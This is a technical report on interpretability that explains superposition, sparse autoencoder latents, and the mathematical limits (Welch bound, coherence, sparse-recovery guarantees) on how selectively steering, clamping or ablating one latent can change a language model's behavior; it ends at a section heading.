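# Interference between learned features and the limits of targeted behavioral edits

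## Features, sparse autoencoders and single-latent edits

At each layer, a large language model computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of one), and later layers use these activations. Interpretability researchers study what information an activation carries and in what form. Since 2023, one of their main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, much simpler network that reconstructs an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

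One possible use of these directions is to edit a model's behavior. If one of them represents the Golden Gate Bridge, adding more of it to the activation should make the model talk about the bridge, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that this happened with Claude 3 Sonnet. But such edits often change other things as well. One suspected cause is that models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and pushing along one also pushes a little along others.

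### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: the text is in French, say, or the current token belongs to a piece of code. Under the linear representation hypothesis each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation is roughly a weighted sum of those directions. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers, feature values $f_i$ and unit-length directions $w_i$,

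$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i .$$

Only this last step is linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the value $f_i$ can depend on the input text in an arbitrarily complicated way.

To read feature $i$ back, one takes the inner product of $x$ with some readout direction $v_i$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications, split the result into parts:

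$$v_i \cdot x = \underbrace{(v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + \text{residual}.$$

The interference term is zero when all the directions are perpendicular and each feature's readout is its own direction. But an $n$-dimensional space can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so in a network with more than $n$ features some directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

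Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions, without being explicitly trained to do so. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it also represented extra features in overlapping directions. Sparse features seldom interfere because they are seldom active together, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) can filter out much of the small interference that remains. It is a hypothesis that the same account holds for large language models, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how well their findings generalize.

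A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weaker evidence of superposition than it seems. As a counterexample, Shi and colleagues take two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but interference depends on the angle between the directions, which is still 90 degrees.

### Three features in a plane

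Shi and colleagues also work through a case small enough to check by hand. Three unit vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. Feature values are zero or positive, and each feature's readout is the ReLU of the inner product between the activation and that feature's vector.

If only feature 1 is active, with value $t$, the three inner products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the readout is exact at any strength. Three features can therefore be recovered from two dimensions when they are active one at a time. If all three are active with the same value $t$, their vectors sum to zero. The activation is then identical to that of an input with no active features, so no readout could tell the two inputs apart.

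The following calculation for the case in between is not from the survey. When features 1 and 2 are active at values $s$ and $t$, the inner products for features 1, 2 and 3 are $s - t/2$, $t - s/2$ and $-(s+t)/2$. Feature 3 correctly reads zero, but the inner product for each active feature is too low by half the other's value, and feature 1 also reads zero if $s$ is no more than half of $t$.

These examples depend heavily on the ReLU. In an even smaller example, Shi and colleagues store two equally rare features in a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions. A ReLU readout fails only when both features are active at once, and the chance of that approaches zero as the features get rarer. The best linear readout explains at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

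The triangle is also enough to produce a side effect (again by arithmetic done here). If only feature 2 is active, at value $t$, and someone adds $\alpha w_1$ to turn feature 1 on, the inner products become $\alpha - t/2$ for feature 1 and $t - \alpha/2$ for feature 2. Feature 1 stays off until $\alpha$ exceeds $t/2$. Feature 2, which the edit was not meant to change, shrinks from the start and reaches zero at $\alpha = 2t$.

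### What a sparse autoencoder computes

In the toy examples the directions are known. In a trained language model nobody knows them, or how many there are, and an SAE is a way of estimating them from a large sample of activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, and their version has become a common reference. Each unit of the SAE is a latent. Latent $i$ has an encoder direction $e_i$, a bias $b_i$, a threshold $\theta_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. The encoder computes a score and compares it with the threshold:

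$$a_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The decoder then adds up the decoder directions of the latents that fired, together with a constant vector, and whatever is left over is the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\, d_i, \qquad x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon .$$

Training minimizes the squared length of $\varepsilon$ plus a penalty proportional to $k$, the number of latents active on an input. The $N$ decoder directions together are called the dictionary.

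Other SAEs differ mainly in the firing rule. TopK SAEs keep the $K$ largest scores. The earliest SAEs used a plain ReLU with a penalty on the sizes of the $z_i$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that raising the threshold of a plain ReLU to shut out noise also distorts every genuine value, because the output is a multiple of the score's distance above the threshold. The rule above, known as JumpReLU, avoids this because scores above the threshold pass through unchanged.

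Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on each token. $N$ can overstate the number of latents in use. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% may be in $\varepsilon$, outside the dictionary.

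Each latent has two directions. The encoder direction $e_i$ determines when latent $i$ fires. The decoder direction $d_i$ is what the latent contributes to the activation, and it is what people add when they steer. Lieberum and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that the two directions start out aligned, and then let them diverge during training while holding every decoder direction at unit length. Letting them differ is useful because, as Shi and colleagues note, a separately chosen readout can reduce interference without changing the feature directions. Two sets of overlaps therefore matter for an edit. The products $d_i \cdot d_j$ for $i \neq j$ describe how crowded the dictionary is, and the largest of them in absolute value is its coherence. The products $e_i \cdot d_j$ describe how strongly latent $i$ responds when someone adds $d_j$ to the activation.

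Lieberum and colleagues call a unit of the SAE a "latent" to distinguish it from the model's own features, which it may or may not match. Older papers, including both of Anthropic's above, use the same name for both. Two kinds of mismatch are common. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a single latent, typically in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in their dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. In feature absorption, which the sparsity penalty encourages, a general latent does not fire where a more specific latent has taken over its content. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the example of a latent for tokens starting with S that fires on 95% of them and misses the other 5% for no apparent reason.

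### Steering, clamping and ablation

Since $x$ equals the reconstruction plus the error, one can change a single coefficient $z_j$ and leave everything else in place, $\varepsilon$ included. The three standard edits to latent $j$ are then simple additions to the original activation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{steering:} \quad & x' = x + \alpha\, d_j \\
\text{clamping to } c: \quad & x' = x + (c - z_j)\, d_j \\
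\text{zero-ablation:} \quad & x' = x - z_j\, d_j .
\end{aligned}$$

Keeping $\varepsilon$ matters because passing only the edited reconstruction to the next layer also deletes the error, and any damage from that deletion looks like a side effect of editing latent $j$. In one circuit-analysis experiment that Shi and colleagues review, removing the errors of SAEs on the residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output) severely disrupted the model. When the error is kept, clamping a latent to the value it already has changes nothing, as it should.

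Steering and ablation differ most in how the size of the edit is set. In steering, the experimenter chooses the dose $\alpha$. Decoder directions have unit length, so the activation moves by exactly $|\alpha|$, whether or not the latent was active. Ablation removes only the latent's existing contribution, so the activation moves by $z_j$, which depends on the input and is zero when the latent is inactive.

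Clamping mixes ablation and steering, and the sign of the edit depends on the latent's current value. Clamping a latent to 5 adds 3 units of $d_j$ where the latent was at 2 but subtracts 3 units where it was at 8. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used additive steering with a fixed $\alpha$ of 1 to avoid these sign flips. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an SAE can help remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model by clamping latents to negative values only when they fire. Their edit acts only on active latents, as ablation does, but its strength can be chosen freely, as in steering.

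According to Lieberum and colleagues, raw activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so the same dose $\alpha$ may be a large change at one site and barely noticeable at another. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, correct for this by multiplying $\alpha$ by a scale factor for the layer. For each direction, they also search for the widest range of doses at which the model still writes normal text.

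Ablation has a different weakness as a test. Karvonen and colleagues observe that zeroing latents removes a concept completely only if one has found all the latents that carry it, whereas pushing a few latents hard can change behavior even when the concept is spread over many. A small effect from ablating one latent could therefore mean either that the concept has little influence on the model's behavior on those inputs, or that splitting and absorption have left most of the concept in other latents.

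### Where side effects appear

A side effect is a change in any latent or behavior other than the intended one. The most direct place to look for side effects is the edited layer. When the encoder is run again on $x'$, the score of latent $i$ changes by $\alpha\,(e_i \cdot d_j)$, which can be computed from the SAE's weights for a given $\alpha$. Whether $z_i$ changes also depends on where the score was relative to the threshold before the edit. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) instead measures effects on the steered layer's latents using text that the steered model generates, so its measurements also reflect everything the model did between the edit and the finished text.

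One can also look further downstream. Duan steers a latent at layer 8 of the small model GPT-2-small and reads a second SAE at layer 10. The main measure is the number of frequently active downstream latents that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the shift in the model's logits (its scores for the possible next tokens). For a small edit, the change in a downstream latent is approximately

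$$\Delta u_i \approx \alpha\, \nabla \phi_i(x) \cdot d_j ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is that latent's activation as a function of the activation at the steered layer. The formula has the same shape as the one for the edited layer, with a gradient in place of the encoder direction. But the gradient passes through the layers in between and can change with the context, so no list of SAE weights contains it.

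Finally, an edit can be measured by its effect on behavior, which is what a user would notice. Ong and colleagues use a language model to grade steered answers to 96 prompts on 67 behaviors, such as concision and refusal, on a scale from 1 to 4. They then measure how each grade changes with the dose. Their steering directions are differences between average activations on contrasting prompts, so their findings apply to single-latent edits only by analogy.

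These levels need not agree, so a forecast of side effects has to specify the level at which it applies. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.086, but steering for one trait also changed behavior associated with other traits. The levels can also disagree in the other direction. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE with 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

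Duan asks whether we can predict what an edit will disturb before anyone makes it, as do Ong and colleagues. The alternative is to make every edit and measure its effects, which required Ong and colleagues to generate about 128,000 texts per model and grade each on all 67 behaviors. The overlaps between encoder and decoder directions can be computed without running the model, so the question is how far this geometry alone can predict the effects of editing one latent.

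## Mathematical limits on keeping many directions apart

In a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, some directions must overlap, but the overlap can be very small. Frame theory, the study of sets of more than $n$ vectors in $n$-dimensional space, gives the minimum overlap. Compressed sensing studies how to recover a few active terms from their sum despite the overlap. Several papers from 2026 apply both fields to superposition. The number of dimensions needed grows like $k$, the number of active features, in some theorems and like $k^2$ in others, because the theorems differ in how the features are read and in whether the guarantee must cover every possible combination of active features.

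### A floor under the overlap

Let the unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$ be the columns of a matrix $W$ with $n$ rows. Their inner products form an $N \times N$ matrix $G = W^\top W$, with ones on the diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. Shi and colleagues derive a minimum for the overlaps from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of $G$. The eigenvalues add up to the trace of $G$, which is $N$, and at most $n$ of them are nonzero, because the vectors lie in $n$ dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared entries of $G$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $n$ numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so

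$$\sum_{i,j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{n} \lambda_m^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{n} \lambda_m\Big)^2 = \frac{N^2}{n}.$$

The diagonal contributes $N$ to the left-hand side. Subtracting it leaves the total-overlap bound:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N(N-n)}{n}.$$

The three vectors at 120 degrees meet this bound exactly. Their six ordered pairs each have a squared overlap of $\tfrac14$, for a total of $\tfrac32$, which matches the formula. Sets of unit vectors that reach the minimum are tight frames, which spread evenly over all the dimensions.

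There are $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average one. Dividing by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives the Welch bound on the coherence:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}.$$

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, and the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released for that model include dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 directions. The Welch bound is about 0.0193 for the smaller dictionary and 0.0205 for the larger one (calculated here, like the other figures for this model below), so a fourfold increase in dictionary size raises the bound by only 6%. However large the dictionary, the bound never exceeds $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.0208, which corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees.

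No dictionary of either size can reach its floor. Equality requires an equiangular tight frame, which is a tight frame in which every pair of vectors has the same absolute overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that a real frame of this kind with $N > n+1$ and $N \ne 2n$ can exist only if $1/\mu$ is an odd integer. At the two floors, $1/\mu$ would be 51.8 and 48.9.

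Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of $1/\sqrt{n}$, almost exactly the floor, but some pairs overlap much more. A random dictionary of 16,384 directions has 134 million pairs, and by a normal approximation the largest overlap among them is about 0.12, six times the floor.

The total-overlap bound and the Welch bound assume only that the directions have unit length, so they hold for any SAE decoder with the usual normalization. They are only lower bounds, and a trained dictionary's overlaps can be far above them. Even a dictionary with the minimum total overlap can contain exact duplicates. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) constructs an example by stacking several copies of the same perpendicular basis. Seven copies in 2,304 dimensions give 16,128 directions with the minimum possible total overlap, but each direction has six exact copies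 that no readout can distinguish from it.

### Readouts that differ from the written directions

The Gram matrix compares written directions with each other, whereas interference is the dot product $v_i \cdot w_j$ of one feature's readout direction and another feature's written direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the difference with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Using numbers chosen for this report, suppose the model writes cat along $(1, 0)$ and happy along $(0.8, 0.6)$. The cat readout $(1, -\tfrac43)$ returns 1 for cat and 0 for happy, and the happy readout $(0, \tfrac53)$ returns 0 for cat and 1 for happy. The two features therefore don't interfere, even though their written directions have a cosine of 0.8.

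Two features in two dimensions are not in superposition, but Garg and colleagues extend the idea to large sets. They start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and two more, $a^*$ and $b^*$. They then add a multiple of $a^*$ to every written direction and the same multiple of $b^*$ to every readout:

$$w_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad v_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

With $\lambda = 3$, any two written directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while each written direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own readout. The products $v_i \cdot w_j$ for $i \neq j$ are still close to zero, because $a^*$ and $b^*$ are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the $c_i$. A dictionary's coherence can therefore be very high without harming linear readout.

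With written directions scaled to length 1, the readouts in this example need a length of about 10 to return the right value, so they also amplify anything else in the activation that lies along them. Garg and colleagues prove that the unusual arrangements are impossible if written directions and readouts all have length close to 1 and the readout error is small. Under those conditions, each feature's readout nearly coincides with its written direction, and the written directions of different features are nearly perpendicular.

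The relevant measure of interference is therefore the cross-coherence, which is the largest $|v_i \cdot w_j|$ for $i \ne j$ after scaling every readout so that $v_i \cdot w_i = 1$. In an SAE, this means comparing $e_i \cdot d_j$ with $e_i \cdot d_i$. The scaling matters because shrinking a readout by a factor of ten shrinks both its interference and its signal by that factor, leaving their ratio unchanged.

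Choosing separate readouts can reduce the interference in a badly arranged dictionary, but not below the Welch floor. Borobia and colleagues prove this with almost the same argument as before. The matrix $M = V^\top W$ of all products $v_i \cdot w_j$ has rank at most $n$, and its trace is $N$ after the scaling. The trace of a matrix of rank at most $n$ is never more than $\sqrt{n}$ times the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the sum for $M$ is at least $N^2/n$. The remaining steps are the same as for the Gram matrix.

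One can also compute a limit for each feature of a particular dictionary. If the readout of feature $i$ returns 1 when the feature has value 1, then, as Borobia and colleagues show,

$$\sum_{j \ne i} (v_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{h_i} - 1, \qquad h_i = w_i^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} w_i .$$

The number $h_i$ is the feature's leverage, which is small when the rest of the dictionary densely covers the feature's direction. The leverages always average $n/N$, and the sum of the limits over all features is smallest when the leverages are equal.

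Borobia and colleagues computed leverages for 24 published SAE decoders and 16 weight matrices from the MLP layers of a language model. With the best readouts, the mean squared interference was between 0.55% and 20% above the floor. For random matrices of the same shapes, it was within 0.05% of the floor. Trained dictionaries are fairly close to the floor on average, but random ones are closer, so a value near the floor is not evidence that training arranged the directions well.

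### Recovering a sparse combination

Suppose now that an activation $x$ is exactly a sum of $k$ of the $N$ directions, $x = \sum_j f_j w_j$. Because $N$ is larger than $n$, infinitely many other combinations of the directions add up to the same $x$. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, survey the conditions under which the sparsest combination is unique and an efficient method finds it. The standard method is basis pursuit, which chooses, among all combinations that reproduce $x$, the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. A condition due to David Donoho and Michael Elad guarantees that this recovers $f$ whenever

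$$k < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right).$$

The proof needs only the definition of coherence. Any other combination that gives the same $x$ has coefficients $f + h$, where $\sum_j h_j w_j = 0$. Taking the inner product with $w_i$ shows that $h_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} h_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$, and therefore

$$|h_i| \le \mu \sum_{j \ne i} |h_j|, \qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad |h_i| \le \frac{\mu}{1+\mu} \sum_j |h_j| .$$

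Under the condition on $k$, any $k$ entries of $h$ hold less than half of its sum of absolute values. Adding $h$ to $f$ therefore removes less than half of that sum at the $k$ positions where $f$ is active, and adds more than half at the positions where $f$ is zero. So $f + h$ has a larger sum of absolute values than $f$ and is not the basis pursuit solution. It also cannot have $k$ or fewer nonzero entries, because the nonzero entries of $h$ would then fit into two groups of $k$ positions, each holding less than half of its sum, and the two groups could not add up to the whole.

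The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Even at the unattainable lower bound on coherence, 0.0193, it covers at most 26 active features. For a random dictionary with a coherence of 0.12, it covers four. SAEs often have more active latents than this. For example, Borobia and colleagues measured dictionaries for Pythia-160m, whose activations have 768 numbers, with $k$, the number of active latents, fixed at 64. The Welch bound limits the guarantee for those dictionaries to 15. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so recovery may still succeed when more features are active.

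One reason for the weakness is that $\mu$ depends on a single pair. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, introduced a finer measure, the cumulative coherence or Babel function, which adds up a direction's $k$ largest overlaps:

$$\mu_1(k) = \max_i \; \max_{\substack{S \not\ni i \\ |S| = k}} \; \sum_{j \in S} |w_i \cdot w_j| .$$

Basis pursuit and a greedy method that picks one direction at a time both recover $k$ active features if $\mu_1(k) + \mu_1(k-1) < 1$. Since $\mu_1(k)$ is at most $k\mu$, this condition covers every case that the coherence condition covers and can cover many more. In a dictionary where each direction has one neighbor at a cosine of 0.3 and overlaps of at most 0.01 with all the others, the coherence condition guarantees recovery of up to two active features, while the Babel function condition guarantees recovery of up to 21 (calculated here).

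Restricted isometry goes further by considering whole combinations instead of adding up pairs. A dictionary has this property at sparsity $s$, with constant $\delta_s$, if for every $f$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries

$$(1 - \delta_s)\,\|f\|^2 \;\le\; \|Wf\|^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta_s)\,\|f\|^2 .$$

The relevant sparsity is $2k$, because two different combinations of $k$ active features differ in at most $2k$ coefficients. If the dictionary roughly preserves the length of that difference, the two combinations cannot produce the same activation. Vompa (2026) recounts in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$ is enough for basis pursuit to recover every $k$-sparse combination. Suitable random dictionaries satisfy this with $n$ of order $k \log(N/k)$. The number of recoverable active features can then grow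 almost in proportion to $n$, whereas the coherence condition guarantees recovery of at most about $\sqrt{n}/2$ when $N$ is much larger than $n$.

If two directions have cosine $c$, setting one coefficient to $1$ and the other to $-1$ gives $\|f\|^2 = 2$ and $\|Wf\|^2 = 2 - 2c$, so $\delta_2$ is at least $c$. A single pair with a cosine above 0.414 therefore violates the condition and removes the guarantee for the whole dictionary (derived here). Feature splitting may produce such near-duplicate pairs.

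These theorems also assume that the dictionary is known and that $x$ is an exact sparse sum, but SAE reconstructions leave an error. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) shows that recovery from noisy observations is unstable in general, but that stable recovery is possible if the combination is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favorable structure. These recovery results concern solving an optimization problem for each activation, whereas a standard SAE encoder or a single layer of a model performs a much simpler computation.

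### Reading every feature with one linear map

An SAE encoder uses the same readout directions for every input. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions this kind of readout needs. They look for written directions $W$ and readouts $V$ such that every feature value comes back with an error below $\epsilon$,

$$\max_i \big|(V^\top W f)_i - f_i\big| < \epsilon ,$$

for every $f$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries between $-1$ and $1$. They prove that a number of dimensions of order $k^2 \log N$ is enough for a fixed $\epsilon$, and that one needs at least order

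$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{N}{k} .$$

The required number of dimensions $n$ grows nearly quadratically with $k$, whereas basis pursuit needs only linear growth. However, $n$ still grows only logarithmically with the number of features $N$, so for fixed $k$ the number of features can grow exponentially with $n$.

An $n$ of order $k^2 \log N$ is enough because random directions have low enough coherence. If readouts equal written directions and the coherence is below $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can contribute at most $k \cdot \epsilon/k = \epsilon$ of interference. Random directions reach a coherence of $\mu$ once $n$ is of order $(\log N)/\mu^2$. Substituting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ gives $k^2 (\log N)/\epsilon^2$, which is of order $k^2 \log N$ for fixed $\epsilon$.

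The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of $V$ and $W$, including arrangements like the one above, where the written directions overlap heavily. Showing that some written directions must be close together is therefore not enough. Garg and colleagues instead use the matrix $M = V^\top W$ to show that with too few dimensions, some readout must overlap with many written directions.

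1. Turning on feature $i$ alone shows that the diagonal entry $M_{ii}$ is within $\epsilon$ of 1. Turning on any $k$ other features shows that their entries in row $i$ must add up to less than $\epsilon$ in absolute value.
2. It follows that no row can have $2k$ off-diagonal entries larger than $\epsilon/k$ in absolute value. At least $k$ of them would have the same sign, and turning on those $k$ features would push the readout past $\epsilon$.
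3. A theorem by Noga Alon states that an $r \times r$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries smaller than $\eta$ has a rank of at least order $\log r / (\eta^2 \log(1/\eta))$. Set $\eta$ to about $\epsilon/k$. Since the rank of $M$ is at most $n$, a value of $n$ below this bound means that every group of $r$ features contains a pair with an entry larger than $\epsilon/k$.
4. Now draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line for each such pair. Every group of $r$ points contains a line, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least $N^2/(2r) - N/2$ lines. Some row of $M$ then has at least $N/(2r) - \tfrac12$ large entries. For $r = N/(4k+1)$ this is exactly $2k$, which step 2 ruled out.

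Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for binary features when the readout only has to decide, with a threshold, whether each feature is on or off. They conclude that a bias followed by an increasing activation function does not change the scaling.

The theorem gives growth rates with unspecified constants and applies only when $N$ is large relative to $k$. For an error of one half, its condition amounts to $N > 20k^3$, which a dictionary of 16,384 directions satisfies only up to $k = 9$. The theorem also does not cover decoders that use more computation. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse decoding, and suggests that models may therefore use features that a standard SAE cannot read, though it is unknown whether they do.

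Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact limit for a narrower setting, where features are on or off, each feature is read along the direction it is written in, and each has its own threshold. For an equiangular tight frame with $N > n+1$, this readout identifies every set of up to $\lfloor \tfrac12 \lceil 1/\mu \rceil \rfloor$ active features but fails for some larger set. With 50 directions in 25 dimensions, $\mu$ is $\tfrac17$ and the limit is 3. The limit that holds for every set can be much lower than the number of features that can be identified in a particular set. In one example they plot from a frame of this size, six features are active and a single threshold picks out all six correctly.

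Borobia and colleagues found the same gap in published dictionaries. For each dictionary, they calculated a number of active features at which at least one feature has no reliable linear readout with a threshold, because any such readout fails for some combination of the other features. This number ranged from 13 to 45. At the sparsities people use in practice, the calculation rules out a reliable readout for nearly every feature, and it does the same for random directions. SAEs would be useless if such combinations were common.

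### Worst-case and typical cross-talk

The interference on feature $i$ is a sum of $k$ terms of the form $f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$ when readouts equal written directions. In the worst case every overlap has the maximum size $\mu$ and every term has the same sign, so the total for features of size 1 is $k\mu$. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel. Their variances add instead, each is about $1/n$ for random directions, and the typical size of the sum is

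$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} .$$

For $k = 50$ and $n = 2304$, the worst-case interference is about 1.0, as large as the signal itself, even if the coherence is at its lower bound. The typical interference is about 0.15.

Even a typical interference of 0.15 can cause errors when there are many features. Suppose 50 features have value 1, the other 16,334 are off, and the interference follows a normal distribution. With a threshold of 0.5, an inactive feature needs interference of 3.4 standard deviations to appear active. This is rare for any one feature but should happen to five or six of them on each input. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the expected number of false alarms to 0.4, but misses 0.15 active features on average. Fifty active features are therefore near the limit of what a simple threshold can identify without error in this space.

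The threshold is essential because a linear readout alone cannot recover the features' values accurately. Shi and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, the total error of any linear readout over all features is at least $N - n$ times the variance of one feature. A linear readout can therefore explain at most $n/N$ of the variance on average, or 14% in this example, however sparse the features are. A threshold can still detect the features almost perfectly. Each feature is almost always zero, so its variance is only 0.003, while the variance of the interference is seven times as large, at 0.022. But an active feature has the value 1, which is almost seven standard deviations of interference away from 0.

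Two of the 2026 papers turn the typical case into theorems. Vompa assumes that the directions are random and independent of the feature values, which lie between $-1$ and $1$. For any one set of $k$ active features, chosen before the directions are drawn, all readouts are then accurate to within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta} .$$

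This noiseless version of the formula grows linearly in $k$. Vompa compared a normal approximation with 40,000 simulated trials per combination of settings, in spaces of 64 to 512 dimensions. The approximation became a close estimate of the failure rate as failures became rare.

This theorem applies to a set of active features fixed before the random dictionary is drawn. Any given dictionary still fails for some sets, since one that worked for all of them would contradict the nearly quadratic lower bound. Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead fix the dictionary and draw the active features at random, each independently and with the same probability. If the dictionary is a nearly tight frame with low coherence, thresholds identify the active features with high probability as long as their expected number is below order $n / \log N$.

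Both guarantees scale better than the worst case, but the constants matter at the size of a real model. The table shows the results of applying them to $n = 2304$ and $N = 16{,}384$, calculated for this report. The calculations assume features with value 0 or 1, a threshold halfway between and, where the guarantee is probabilistic, a 1% failure probability.

| Guarantee | Holds for | Dictionary | Active features covered |
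|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, coherence condition | every combination | at the Welch floor, which is unattainable | 26 |
| Basis pursuit, coherence condition | every combination | random | 4 |
| Linear readout, construction by Garg and colleagues | every combination | random | 4 |
| Linear readout, Vompa | one combination fixed in advance | random | 19 |
| Linear readout, Ivanitskiy and colleagues | random combinations | tight, at the Welch floor | about 12 on average |

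The theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues gives no guarantee here if the coherence exceeds 0.05, so it does not cover a typical random dictionary. The numbers in the table are also lower than the rough estimate of 50 from the normal approximation, because the proofs use inequalities that are not tight.

A trained model may not satisfy the assumptions behind either theorem. Features in text do not occur independently, and training can place features that occur together in similar directions. Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as an example. Such features have positive overlaps and are active on the same inputs, so their contributions add instead of canceling. If ten active features each overlap with an eleventh by 0.1, they typically shift its readout by about 0.3 when the signs are random, but by 1, the full value of an active feature, when all the signs are positive.

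## What the limits predict for an edit to one latent

The bounds on recovery concern inputs that activate several features at once. An edit to one latent is simpler because it adds a multiple of one direction to the activation. Its effect on the other latents' scores follows from the overlaps alone, and the number of active features matters only when thresholds are applied. The derivations and figures below are original unless the text credits a source.

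### The shift in the other latents

Steering latent $j$ changes the score of another latent $i$ by

$$\Delta a_i = \big(e_i \cdot (x + \alpha d_j) + b_i\big) - \big(e_i \cdot x + b_i\big) = \alpha\,(e_i \cdot d_j).$$

The original activation and the bias cancel, so the shift is the same on every input and exactly proportional to the dose $\alpha$. Ablation replaces $\alpha$ with $-z_j$, so its shifts vary from input to input. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the steering rule for decoder directions, in which steering along one direction shifts another by about $\alpha c$, where $c$ is their cosine similarity. This version assumes that each latent's readout points along its decoder direction, which is only roughly true of a trained SAE.

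As before, we scale the encoder directions so that $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$ for every latent. The score of the edited latent $i$ rises by $\alpha$, and the score of every other latent $j$ changes by $\alpha$ times the overlap $e_j \cdot d_i$. The ratio of the side effect to the intended effect does not depend on $\alpha$, so as long as no latent crosses a threshold, reducing $\alpha$ makes the edit weaker but no more selective.

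The total-overlap bound limits how small these shifts can be. Averaged over all choices of the edited latent $j$,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (\Delta a_i)^2 \;\ge\; \alpha^2 \left(\frac{N}{n} - 1\right),$$

even if the encoder directions differ from the decoder directions. A particular latent can do better than the average. If $d_j$ is perpendicular to every other encoder direction, steering latent $j$ shifts no other score. But the remaining latents then have only $n-1$ dimensions between them, so they interfere with each other slightly more.

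### An example with 16,384 latents

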